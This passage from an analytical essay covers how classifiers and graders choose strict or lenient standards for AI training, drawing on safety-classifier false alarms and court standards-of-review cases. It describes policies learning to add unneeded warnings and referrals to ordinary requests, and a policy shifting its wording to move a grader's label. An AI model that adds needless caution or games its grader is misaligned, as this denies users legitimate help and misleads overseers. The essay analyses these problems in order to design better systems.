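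Outside tests give a better idea of the false-alarm rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. The difference is the share of questions that the classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifier must have flagged at least 37.6% of the test. Since these are exam questions, nearly all of those flags were presumably false alarms.

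That rate applies to difficult science questions at one point in time. On Vals AI's overall index, counting flags as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that used harmless multiple-choice questions, also warns that a measured rate can go out of date because the classifier can change even when the model does not.

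A false alarm does less harm when the weaker model can do the job, as Opus 4.8 could on many of the GPQA questions. False alarms may do more harm on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with a pass rate of 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly and had not turned on the fallback got no answer to flagged requests.

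Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company accepted these errors. Legitimate and dangerous biology can look alike. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. The company therefore included a *safety margin*, a band of requests that the classifier would flag even though they were very likely harmless.

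This choice can be reasonable when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm that a fallback would prevent and L the loss to a legitimate user. A fallback is worthwhile if

p · H > (1 − p) · L.

If H is 10,000 times L, the system should fall back even when the chance of danger is only slightly above 1 in 10,000. For the NRA summary, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the grader should demand balance only if the user more likely than not wanted it. "When in doubt, be strict" is therefore a sensible rule only for some categories. Even in biology, L can be large, for instance if the fallback delays a new treatment.

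In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually reach Fable 5. At that time, the classifier still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made the model unsuitable for professional biology research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable. Access therefore depends partly on who is asking, not only on the wording of the request.

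### When the strict category is rare

A classifier can be accurate and still apply a strict standard mostly to the wrong requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests belong to a strict category, the rest are ordinary, and the classifier gets 95% of each kind right. It correctly identifies 19 of the 20 strict requests, but it also misclassifies 49 of the 980 ordinary ones as strict. The strict standard then applies to 68 requests, of which 49 (72%) are ordinary.

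In general, if b is the share of requests that belong to the strict category, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrongly placed requests in the strict group is

(1 − b) · f ÷ [(1 − b) · f + b · s].

The result depends heavily on how rare the category is:

| Strict requests per 1,000 | Accuracy on each kind | Correctly caught | Wrongly included | Share that does not belong |
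|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 20 | 99% | 19.8 | 9.8 | 33% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 49.9 | 96% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. In the original example, a classifier that labeled every request ordinary would be right 98% of the time but miss every request that needed the strict standard. If a classifier catches 19 of the 20 strict requests, it must mislabel fewer than about 1.9% of ordinary requests as strict for most of the requests in the strict group to belong there.

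In training, the policy would learn the strict standard mainly from ordinary requests. If that standard rewards warnings and referrals to a professional, the policy would learn to add them to questions that only resemble dangerous ones. The 49 mistakes would probably be concentrated among certain users. A nurse who asks about maximum doses, or a novelist who writes about poison, is much more likely to have a request misclassified than someone asking for a recipe, and it may happen to them every week.

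### Settling a disputed word for everyone

All these calculations assume that each request has a correct category, but some categories depend on words that careful people interpret differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a language model picks one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the ways people normally argue about what the word means.

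They apply the term to words with vague boundaries and to words with several meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue because reviewing every book by hand would have taken too long.

People and institutions also decide what vague words mean, and often do it badly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat language models differently. Models are cheap to use and always available, so one interpretation can affect very many cases. Users may treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague's opinion. And a court or medical body normally gives reasons under its own name, so others can challenge them.

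The harm can be hard to see because the result looks like an ordinary label. An employer might ask a hiring tool for "qualified" candidates and get a ranked list without learning that the tool ranked unbroken employment above breadth of experience. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this *normative smuggling*, meaning that the model's values replace the user's while the result looks neutral. They also describe the loss of borderline cases. Researchers who sort interviews into themes may set aside passages that don't fit well and later revise the themes because of them. If a model assigns every passage to a theme, no passages are left over to prompt that revision.

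Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes a particular kind of harm. They give examples of these harms but do not measure how often they occur. Some of the examples also raise opposing concerns, that models all interpret a word the same way and that models adopt incompatible definitions of hate speech.

A grader still has to hold all answers to a prompt to one standard, but this penalizes answers that follow another reasonable interpretation. Take the earlier request for a persuasive speech against vaccination for a school debate, and suppose 60 of 100 careful reviewers would grade it as persuasion and 40 as health information. A grader that labels every such request as persuasion acts as if all 100 had agreed. A speech that keeps to accurate medical claims will lose every time to a more persuasive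 but misleading one, and the policy will gradually stop writing speeches like it.

The accurate speech could still lose if many reviewers' grades were averaged, because training favors the answer with the higher average. But the developer would see that the reviewers disagreed, and could decide whether the policy should ask users what they want or offer both kinds of speech.

### Which cases a person gets to see

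Organizations often plan to have people check the outputs a classifier is least confident about. How much this helps depends on which outputs the system selects. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with human coders' labels. She ran the model in eight reasonable configurations that differed in, for example, whether the prompt contained worked examples or asked for reasoning first.

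The eight configurations were almost equally accurate, matching the human label for 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions, but different configurations gave different labels to 24.3% of the questions. Random variation between runs doesn't explain most of this disagreement. When Yorke later ran one configuration five times without changing it, two runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of the labels. The two most common topics also swapped places under three of the configurations.

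Yorke then simulated a rule that sends an output to a human reviewer if the model's score for its label is below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, the rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, which for 1,200 questions would be about 11 to 490. A public body could therefore choose a configuration for its cost or convenience and unknowingly remove nearly all human review.

Part of this range comes from how the system obtained the score. It used the model's probability for a topic code at one point in the output. In configurations that wrote reasoning or free text first, that point could come before the final label, so the score did not always measure confidence in that label. Someone running such a system would see only a score and a threshold, and could easily assume that 0.99 meant the same in every configuration. Yorke did not test whether reviewers would have corrected the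 flagged outputs.

Sending a question to a reviewer whenever the configurations disagree would avoid relying on that score, but it would miss the errors they share. On 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. Some of those human labels may be disputable, but a reviewer who saw only the disagreements would never consider them. Excluding the disputed questions from the evaluation raised one configuration's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its labels changed.

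## How courts choose how closely to review a decision

Anyone who checks a grader's label has to decide how much weight to give it. Replacing every label the reviewer would not have chosen wastes the grader's work, but accepting any label that isn't absurd leaves many mistakes in place. Appeal courts make a similar decision in every case, usually by classifying the disputed question as one of law or of fact.

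### Three levels of deference

Under *de novo* review, the appeal court considers the question as if for the first time, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2018) puts it. Under *clear-error* review, the judges reverse a finding only if they are firmly convinced that the trial court made a mistake. *Substantial-evidence* review, which courts mostly use for government agencies, is slightly more deferential. The finding stands unless any reasonable person deciding the case would have had to reach the opposite conclusion.

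| What the appeal judges think of the finding | De novo | Clear error | Substantial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably wrong | Reverse | Uphold | Uphold |
| Definitely wrong, but a reasonable person could have made it | Reverse | Reverse | Uphold |
| So wrong that no reasonable person could have made it | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse |

American appeal courts defer to trial judges on questions of fact because a trial judge has watched the witnesses and can better decide who was lying, while the appeal court has only a written record. Such a finding also affects only one case, whereas a ruling on what a statute means affects everyone the statute covers. Appeal courts therefore review those rulings de novo, which means without deferring to the trial judge. Otherwise, judges in neighboring courtrooms could give the same words different meanings.

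The choice is hardest for *mixed questions*, which ask whether settled facts meet a legal test. Two people may agree that a driver was doing 45 miles an hour in heavy rain but disagree about whether that was negligent. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (Newman, 2026), a federal appeals judge describes four ways in which courts have reviewed such rulings. Some courts reviewed them de novo, and others reviewed them for clear error. Some separated the factual and legal parts and reviewed each by its own standard. Others asked whether the question was mainly factual or mainly legal and applied the matching standard to the whole ruling. The Supreme Court admitted in 1982 that its decisions had been inconsistent, and in 2018 it adopted the fourth method.

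### A debt sold for $5,000

The 2018 case was *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge*. According to Justice Kagan's opinion, published by FindLaw, a bankrupt company called Lakeridge owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its owner, MBP. Lakeridge proposed a plan that would have reduced both creditors' rights, and U.S. Bank refused. A bankruptcy court can sometimes impose such a plan over one creditor's objection, but only if another affected group of creditors agrees, and the agreement of an "insider" does not count. MBP was an insider because it owned Lakeridge.

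Kathleen Bartlett, who sat on MBP's board and was an officer of Lakeridge, then offered MBP's claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000, less than a fifth of a cent for each dollar owed. Rabkin bought it and agreed to the plan. U.S. Bank objected that Rabkin was an insider too, because he and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship and the sale had not been at arm's length. The bankruptcy judge disagreed, finding that Rabkin had made a speculative investment after researching it properly, and that the couple lived apart and kept their finances separate.

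Kagan divided the bankruptcy judge's work into three parts. The judge had to choose a legal test for who counts as an insider, and an appeal court reviews that choice de novo. He had to find out who did what and why, and an appeal court reviews those findings for clear error. Finally, he had to decide whether the facts met the test, which was the mixed question in dispute. Kagan wrote that the standard of review for this last part depends on whether the work is mainly legal or mainly factual. It is mainly legal if the court has to develop a broad legal standard that will guide later cases, and mainly factual if the court has to weigh evidence and judge credibility.

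Kagan then narrowed the question in stages. Under the lower court's test, whether Rabkin was an insider depended on whether the sale was at arm's length, which usually means that the two sides dealt with each other as strangers would. Kagan thought this was about as factual as a mixed question could sound. She also reasoned that appeals courts had never needed to elaborate on the idea of dealing as strangers, so a fresh review of Rabkin's purchase would give other courts little guidance. The Supreme Court unanimously chose clear-error review, and the bankruptcy judge's decision stood.

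The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on how a court words the question. U.S. Bank had described the same issue more generally, as applying an open-ended standard that appeal courts still needed to develop, which makes it sound like a legal question. Justice Sotomayor, writing for four of the nine justices, agreed with the result but pointed out that the Court had taken the lower court's test for insiders as given. A different test might have involved more legal work and led to de novo review. Justice Kennedy added that there was some doubt about whether the bankruptcy judge was right, since nobody had offered the debt to other buyers who might have paid more.

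The wording of a grader's question matters in a similar way. Reviewers asked "Is this medical advice?" may argue about what counts as advice, but they can mostly settle "Does this tell the reader to change a dose?" by reading the answer. If the narrower question leaves out something important, though, as Kennedy suspected the arm's-length test might, reviewers can agree with each other and still reach a bad result.

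### Which judge is better placed

Kagan's test builds on an idea from *Miller v. Fenton*, a murder case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. During a 58-minute interrogation, a New Jersey detective lied to the suspect, saying that the victim was still alive and could identify her attacker. The detective later made this more convincing with a second lie, that she had just died (O'Connor Institute). The suspect confessed, and the state's courts disagreed about whether the police had compelled the confession (*Miller v. Fenton*, 1985). A federal court then had to decide whether to presume that the state courts' final answer was correct, as it would for a finding of fact.

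The Supreme Court held that whether a confession was voluntary is a legal question that federal courts must decide for themselves. It acknowledged that labeling a question "law" or "fact" can be as much about dividing work between judges as about analysis. When the usual definitions don't settle the label, it said, the choice has often depended on which judge is better positioned to decide the issue. Trial judges have less of an advantage in assessing a confession than in assessing testimony, because the confession happened in a police station, where neither they nor the reviewing judges saw it.

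Newman describes another case from the same year in which the Court treated a similar mixture of law and fact as a question of fact. A trial judge had excluded a potential juror who gave unclear answers about the death penalty. The judge was applying a legal standard for bias, but that mostly meant judging whether the juror was sincere, which is hard to do from a written record. The federal courts therefore had to presume that the judge was right.

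Newman doubts that the balance of factual and legal work explains the decisions. In his view, applying a broad standard to facts always makes the standard a little more specific, which is a legal task no matter how many facts are involved. He suggests that judges may instead be considering how much a clear rule is needed. Police officers need to know in advance when they have *probable cause*, meaning good enough grounds to search someone, so appeal courts review that question de novo and build up precedents. "Reasonable care" covers too many situations for precise rules, so appeal courts leave most findings of negligence alone. Newman offers this as a pattern from initial research, and it overlaps with Kagan's test, under which courts also consider whether a ruling would guide later cases.

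### Law for one purpose and fact for another

In American immigration law, the label determines whether a court can hear some deportation cases at all, because Congress has barred review of those decisions except for constitutional claims and "questions of law". When a court can hear a case, the label also helps determine how closely the court reviews the decision.

*Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020) was about whether a court could hear the case. Two people had been deported after criminal convictions, and a later change in the law made them eligible to ask for relief. They had missed the 90-day deadline for reopening their cases, and the immigration authorities refused to extend it, finding that they had not been diligent enough. The Supreme Court held that "questions of law" include mixed questions, so a court could review that decision. Otherwise, no court could correct an official who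 stated the right legal test and then applied it absurdly.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) extended this to a question that depends heavily on facts. Situ Wilkinson had overstayed a tourist visa. He could ask to stay if deporting him would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to his American son, who was seven when officers detained Wilkinson. The son had severe asthma, and Wilkinson supported him with about half his wages. An immigration judge believed the family's testimony but found the hardship no worse than children normally suffer when a parent is deported. Six federal appeals courts had held that courts could not review such a decision (American Immigration Council's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Judicial Review of Mixed Questions*).

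Justice Sotomayor wrote for the majority that applying the hardship standard to settled facts is a question of law, even when most of the work is factual. The courts could therefore hear Wilkinson's case, but they could not reopen findings such as how serious the asthma was. She added that courts would review this mixed question of law and fact deferentially because the question is mainly factual. Justice Alito dissented, objecting that on this reading almost any ruling, even a trial judge's refusal to postpone a hearing, would count as a question of law. Justice Jackson also doubted that Congress had meant "questions of law" so broadly, but accepted that the 2020 decision settled the matter.

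A year later, in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how closely a court should review a decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance". Joshua Bufkin said that his Air Force service had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two found that he did not have it, and one thought the matter debatable. The department decided that the evidence was not in approximate balance and rejected the claim.

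Seven justices classified that decision as mainly factual and held that the reviewing court should look only for clear error. Justice Thomas explained that probable cause is different because it is a constitutional standard based on what a hypothetical reasonable person would have thought, so courts can develop guidance on it over many cases. Comparing four doctors' opinions about one man does not produce such guidance.

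Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented. They saw little difference between the two questions, since both concern whether the evidence meets a legal threshold. They also noted that Congress had amended the law in 2002 to tell the court to "take due account" of the benefit-of-the-doubt rule, after veterans' groups complained that the court was too deferential. If clear-error review was already the practice, the amendment changed nothing. Thomas conceded that the objection was serious but replied that the amendment would be just as redundant under de novo review, because the court already had to review legal questions that way. The National Law Review's *Bufkin v. Collins (No. 23-713)* (2025) notes that the dissent relied heavily on the amendment's history, which does suggest that Congress wanted closer review.

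### The split over persecution

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) ended a disagreement among the appeals courts over asylum. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family, and that men had threatened him after each of several moves within the country. The immigration judge believed him but decided that these events did not amount to persecution. Nobody disputed the facts, so the appeal concerned only whether they met the legal standard.

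The appeals courts had reviewed such decisions in two ways:

| Approach | Appeals courts |
|---|---|
| Substantial-evidence review of the whole decision | First, Fourth, Sixth, Seventh and Tenth Circuits |
| Substantial-evidence review of the facts, de novo review of the legal conclusions | Second, Third, Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits |

In practice, even courts that agreed on the division did not apply it consistently. The Court cited a decision from each of the six circuits in the second row that had blurred the line between finding facts and applying the law to them.

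The justices unanimously held that the whole decision gets substantial-evidence review, including whether the accepted facts amount to persecution. The family had a good argument against this from the statute, which makes only "findings of fact" conclusive unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to disagree. Deciding that accepted facts fall short of persecution is not finding a fact in the ordinary sense. Justice Jackson relied mainly on history. The Court had reviewed an entire persecution decision deferentially in 1992, and four years later Congress wrote a very similar test into the statute. She also thought deference made sense because most of the work in an asylum case is factual, including deciding whether to believe the applicant.

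The decision does not cover what "persecution" means. The family had accepted the lower courts' rule that death threats count as persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant suffering, and the government agreed that a challenge to that rule would get de novo review. A future applicant therefore has a reason to argue that the immigration judge used the wrong test rather than misapplied the right one.

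Taken together, the four cases give similar questions different labels:

| Case | Question about settled facts | What the label determined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guerrero-Lasprilla*, 2020 | Were two people diligent enough? | Whether a court could hear the case | Question of law, so yes |
| *Wilkinson*, 2024 | Was the hardship exceptional? | Whether a court could hear the case | Question of law, so yes |
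| *Bufkin*, 2025 | Was the evidence about evenly balanced? | How closely to review | Mainly factual, so clear error |
| *Urias-Orellana*, 2026 | Did the threats amount to persecution? | How closely to review | Same deference as findings of fact |

*Wilkinson* is easier to reconcile with *Lakeridge* and *Bufkin* than Newman suggests. Newman thinks *Wilkinson* departed from the *Lakeridge* test and *Bufkin* returned to it. But Sotomayor said in *Wilkinson* that review would be deferential, and Jackson explained in 2026 that a label used to decide whether a court can hear a case does not determine how much the court should defer. A broad meaning of "law" also serves a different purpose from deference. It ensures that someone outside the agency can correct its worst mistakes, while deference leaves most decisions with the official who heard the evidence. Justice Traynor had made much the same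 point about "procedure" in the Arizona car-crash case.

A grading system can have problems if it uses one label for two purposes. "High-risk", for example, might determine both whether a person checks an answer and which rubric the grader uses. A developer may want the label to be broad when it triggers a check, because an extra check takes little effort, but narrow when it selects a strict rubric, because that rubric can make ordinary answers worse.

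### Levels of constitutional scrutiny

American courts also choose how strictly to review a law challenged as unconstitutional. Under *rational-basis* review, the law survives if it has a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and nearly all laws do. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires an important aim and a close enough fit between the aim and the law. *Strict scrutiny* requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive means of achieving it, and few laws pass. The test depends on what the law does and to whom, so the parties dispute how to describe the law.

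In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for gender dysphoria in minors. If the law classified people by sex, it had to pass intermediate scrutiny. The majority held that it classified them by age and by the medical use of the drugs, so they applied rational-basis review. The dissenting justices argued that a doctor could not apply the law without knowing the patient's sex, because a teenage boy could still get testosterone for some purposes that the law ruled out for a teenager whose recorded sex was female. Both descriptions of the law are accurate, and the justices disagreed about which one should determine the standard of review.

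Nine days later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. The trial court had used strict scrutiny and blocked the law, the appeals court had used rational-basis review and allowed the age checks, and the Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that the law was aimed at children, who have no right to see the material, and burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Kagan, in dissent, argued that it directly burdened speech that adults have a right to see and so required strict scrutiny, though she accepted that the law might pass even that test.

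### Canada's default and its exceptions

Canada has repeatedly redesigned its rules for choosing how closely courts review government decisions. *Simplification or Semantics?* (Warchuk, 2025) traces this history. Courts once reviewed only questions about an official's *jurisdiction*, or legal power to decide, and gave no deference on them. A judge who disagreed with a decision therefore had a reason to call the disagreement jurisdictional. In 1979 Justice Dickson warned courts against doing this and introduced a deferential standard for legal interpretations within an official's power.

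By 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada was choosing among three standards of review by weighing four factors: whether the statute restricted review by courts, how expert the decision-maker was, what the statute was for, and what kind of question was involved. The factors often favored different standards. In 2008 the Court reduced the standards to two, *correctness*, which means no deference, and *reasonableness*, which is deferential. It also listed which standard would usually apply to certain types of question, but kept the four factors for unsettled cases, and the judges soon disagreed about when to use them.

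In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), seven of the nine judges replaced the factors with a default. Courts now presume that reasonableness applies, because the legislature gave the decision to an official and not to a court. The judgment lists five exceptions:

- The statute itself sets a different standard.
- The statute gives a right to appeal to a court. Questions of law then get correctness, and other questions get a deferential standard called *palpable and overriding error*.
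- The question is constitutional.
- It is a general question of law that is of central importance to the legal system.
- It concerns the boundary between the powers of two or more administrative bodies.

The majority also abolished the separate category for questions of jurisdiction. Officials still have to stay within their legal powers, but a party can no longer get closer review just by calling a disagreement jurisdictional.

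Justices Abella and Karakatsanis agreed with the result but called the majority's reasons "a eulogy for deference". They objected that expertise would no longer count when a court chose the standard, and that rights of appeal would bring many more decisions under correctness review.

Daly's *The Scope and Meaning of Reasonableness Review After Vavilov* (2025) is more positive and finds that the framework has wide support among lawyers. But he accepts that its simple rules produce some odd results, which he describes in *Selecting the Standard of Review after Vavilov* on Administrative Law Matters. Courts give many highly expert economic regulators no deference on law because their statutes include a right of appeal, yet they defer to front-line officials with little or no legal training. A legislature that added a right of appeal to increase scrutiny may also have weakened it on questions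 of fact, because palpable and overriding error, the standard on appeal, is harder to prove than unreasonableness.

The list of exceptions has mostly stayed the same. In 2022 the Supreme Court added one for legal questions that both a court and an administrative body can decide in the first instance. In that case, which concerned copyright in online recordings, the same question about the Copyright Act could otherwise have received different levels of review depending on which of them decided it first. Daly argues that the Court relied on the kind of contextual reasoning *Vavilov* had rejected, and that it acted on a risk of inconsistency when no inconsistency had occurred. A year later, in *Mason*, lawyers including Daly asked for another exception, for important legal questions in immigration cases. The Court refused because the exception would bring back the old uncertainty. Daly lost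 the case but now thinks the clear rule justified the refusal.

### What happened after Vavilov

Warchuk studied whether *Vavilov* had made it simpler to choose a standard, using more than 18,000 decisions of Canada's Federal Court and more than 2,000 of its Federal Court of Appeal, from 2008 to 2024. He gave each decision to a language model, Gemini Flash 2.5, with a fixed list of mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the court had explicitly chosen reasonableness for at least one issue. The model processed about 28,000 decisions in a day, some of which he then excluded as irrelevant.

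Warchuk and two research assistants checked samples by hand. The assistants disagreed with the model on 1.3% of answers for the Federal Court and 4.1% for the appeal court, and Warchuk found slightly lower error rates in his own samples. The model could not reliably match each issue in a case to its standard of review, partly because judges do not always separate the issues. It also miscounted words, so Warchuk had it copy out the passage on the standard of review and counted the words with a spreadsheet.

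| Measure | 2008–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court: average words spent choosing the standard | 153 | 80 |
| Federal Court: median words | 88 | 49 |
| Appeal court: average words | 259 | 178 |
| Appeal court: median words | 122 | 105 |
| Federal Court: judge noted that the parties agreed on the standard | 17% | 41% |
| Appeal court: judge noted that the parties agreed on the standard | 24% | 30% |
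| Federal Court: no identifiable standard | 17% | 10% |
| Appeal court: no identifiable standard | 37% | 24% |

The average fell by 48% in the Federal Court and 31% in the appeal court. Over the same period, judges wrote longer discussions of three other standards of review, such as the one for unfair procedure, so the fall was not simply a result of judges writing less.

*Vavilov* probably caused only part of the fall. The Federal Court's median had been declining since 2008, so comparing the average of the 12 earlier years with that of the five later ones overstates *Vavilov*'s effect. Federal Court judges had also largely stopped using the four factors, working through all of them in 10% of cases in 2008 but only 1% by the time of *Vavilov*, and increasingly relied on the court's own earlier decisions. Much of the court's work is immigration cases that raise the same issues, which made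 it easier for the judges to settle on a shared practice without the Supreme Court's help.

The rise in agreement between the parties is stronger evidence of *Vavilov*'s effect. The Federal Court's rate of agreement had also been rising before 2020, but it jumped by 19 percentage points that year. When a party accepts the standard its opponent prefers, it is usually because arguing would be pointless. Judges' discussions of the standard grew longer in 2020 because they were explaining the new rules, then quickly became shorter. By 2024, half of the Federal Court's discussions were 41 words or fewer.

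A court can spend less time discussing the standard without the case becoming simpler. After the 2008 reform, critics warned that disputes would move from choosing the standard to deciding what "reasonable" meant. Warchuk measured the choice of standard, not the reasoning that followed, so the same shift could have happened after *Vavilov* without showing up in his figures.

The new default changed courts' choice of standard less than its prominence suggests, because reasonableness was already dominant. The Federal Court applied reasonableness to at least one issue in 96% of cases in the five years before *Vavilov* and 97% in the five years after. The share of cases in which it applied only reasonableness rose from 80% to 92%. In the appeal court, that share fell from 72% to 66%, mainly because appeals under a statute now have their own standards.

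### Whether the standard changes the result

People challenging a government decision in the Federal Court won 38.4% of the time before *Vavilov* and 39.5% afterwards. Their success rate hardly changed even as use of the reasonableness standard rose from under 60% of cases in 2008 to nearly 90% after *Vavilov*. An earlier study by Andrew Green of 1,076 Federal Court decisions, which Warchuk describes, found a similarly stable success rate and no significant link between the standard and the result.

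With a much larger sample, Warchuk did find a link. He used logistic regression, a standard way of modeling a yes-or-no result. If p is the probability that the challenger wins, then for decisions before *Vavilov*

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b · D,

where D is 1 if the court applied only deferential standards and 0 otherwise. In the Federal Court, a is −0.220 and b is −0.342. The model therefore gives the challenger a 44.5% chance of winning without full deference and a 36.3% chance with it. In the appeal court, the chances are 36.9% and 21.7%. The full model also tests whether *Vavilov* changed this relationship, and it found no significant change.

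These results are compatible with the stable success rate. If the share of deferential cases rises by 30 percentage points and deference lowers the chance of winning by about 8 points, the overall success rate should fall by only about 2.5 points (0.3 × 8). Other year-to-year changes could easily hide a drop that small, particularly in a sample of about 1,000 cases.

Knowing the standard still barely helps predict who will win a particular case. Warchuk's models scored 0.53 for the Federal Court and 0.58 for the appeal court on a measure of how well a model separates wins from losses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models predicted that the challenger would lose in every case.

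The link also doesn't show that the standard causes the result. Judges choose the standard and decide the case in the same judgment, so a judge who already thinks a decision is wrong may be more willing to call the question one of law. Officials may also make more mistakes on the questions that get correctness review. The two courts also hear different cases. The appeal court applies correctness about three times as often as the Federal Court but overturns fewer decisions, possibly because many of its cases are weak ones that challengers have already lost once.

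American research has produced a similar disagreement. Richard Pierce compared earlier studies in 2011 and concluded that federal courts upheld agencies about 70% of the time, with little difference between standards. But in 2017 Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies defending their readings of statutes in appeals courts won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* deference and about 39% when judges reviewed the question de novo. *Chevron* told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024. The gap in win rates may overstate the doctrine's effect, because judges who meant to rule against an agency could often avoid the doctrine by finding the statute clear or not mentioning deference.

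The parties' choices can also hide a real effect. Suppose challengers bring 100 cases under de novo review and win 40. Under a deferential standard, they would win 20 of the same 100. But they know the standard has changed, so they drop the 50 weakest cases, all of which they would have lost, and win 20 of the remaining 50. Their success rate is still 40%, although the new standard has halved their wins. Agencies may also take more risks when they expect deference, which would give challengers stronger cases and raise their success rate further.

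A few cases avoid this problem because judges apply two standards to the same decision. In the Canadian copyright case, the majority used correctness and the minority used reasonableness, and both rejected the copyright board's reading. In *Lakeridge*, one appeals judge would have reversed under either standard. But such cases are too few and unusual to show how often the standard matters. Unlike courts, researchers who study graders can test this by keeping the answers the same and changing only the standard, as Bagaria and colleagues did when they reversed the meaning of a criterion.

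## Which routing designs hold up

A developer who grades different tasks by different standards can arrange the classification step in several ways. The legal cases suggest five questions to ask about each one:

- Can the policy move the label? Evelyn Gregory had to create a company and dissolve it within days to get a lower tax rate. A policy only has to change its wording.
- Did the grader know the result when it chose the label? A judge who can see which side each label favors may pick the winner first.
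- How far does the score jump at the boundary? The larger the jump, the more a small change in description is worth.
- Does the grader state the label and give reasons? Critics of the old American conflict-of-laws cases objected most to courts that relabeled a dispute without explaining why.
- Can someone correct a wrong label? The Supreme Court kept deportation rulings on mixed questions open to review partly for this reason.

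### One pair of answers under four rules

The sickle-cell question that Chen and colleagues gave to RM-R1 shows how much the design can matter. With the invented scores used earlier, answer A (the bare list of symptoms) beats answer B (the fuller explanation) 7.0 to 6.9 under the Chat rubric. Under the Reasoning standard, which here counts only accuracy, B wins 8 to 5. Let p be the classifier's confidence that the task is Chat.

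Hard routing applies whichever label is more likely. B wins by 3 points when p is 49%, and A wins by 0.1 when p is 51%.

If the grader weights the two standards by its confidence instead, the scores are

A = 7.0p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p,
B = 6.9p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 1.1p.

A wins only if 3.1p is more than 3, which means that p must be above about 97%.

A third rule uses the lowest score each answer gets under any plausible standard. B then wins by 6.9 to 5, whatever p is. A fourth rule names a winner only if every plausible standard ranks the same answer higher. The two standards here produce different winners, so the pair goes to a person.

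| Rule, when the classifier is 90% sure of Chat | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard routing | 7.0 | 6.9 | A |
| Weighting by confidence | 6.8 | 7.0 | B |
| Lowest score | 5.0 | 6.9 | B |
| Deferral | – | – | A person decides |

Hard routing does badly here because it doesn't account for how many points a wrong choice would lose. Choosing A when the task is really Reasoning loses 3 points, compared with only 0.1 for choosing B when it is really Chat.

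### Fixing the label before any answer exists

A classifier that reads only the prompt cannot favor an answer, and in most single-question training the policy cannot rig its label. The labels are also easy to check, because a person can inspect a sample of them before training starts. If a developer trains on 50,000 prompts and the policy writes eight answers to each, the grader has to score 400,000 answers, but there are only 50,000 labels. If 20 labels in a random sample of 500 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2.6% and 6.1%.

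The drawback is that when the classifier mislabels a prompt, the grader applies the wrong standard to every answer. If the classifier labels the sickle-cell question Chat, A beats B every time the grader compares them. The classifier also misses anything that appears only in the answers.

Some developers show the rubric writer the responses that the rubric will be used to grade, as the instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) do. This helps the writer find criteria on which the responses differ, but it also lets the writer choose criteria that suit a response it already prefers.

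### A default with few exceptions

A developer can instead apply one standard to everything unless the prompt clearly meets a listed exception. Canada's Supreme Court made a similar change in *Vavilov*, and judges now spend fewer words on choosing a standard. A grading system would benefit similarly, because there would be fewer boundaries to argue about and a reviewer would only have to check the exceptions.

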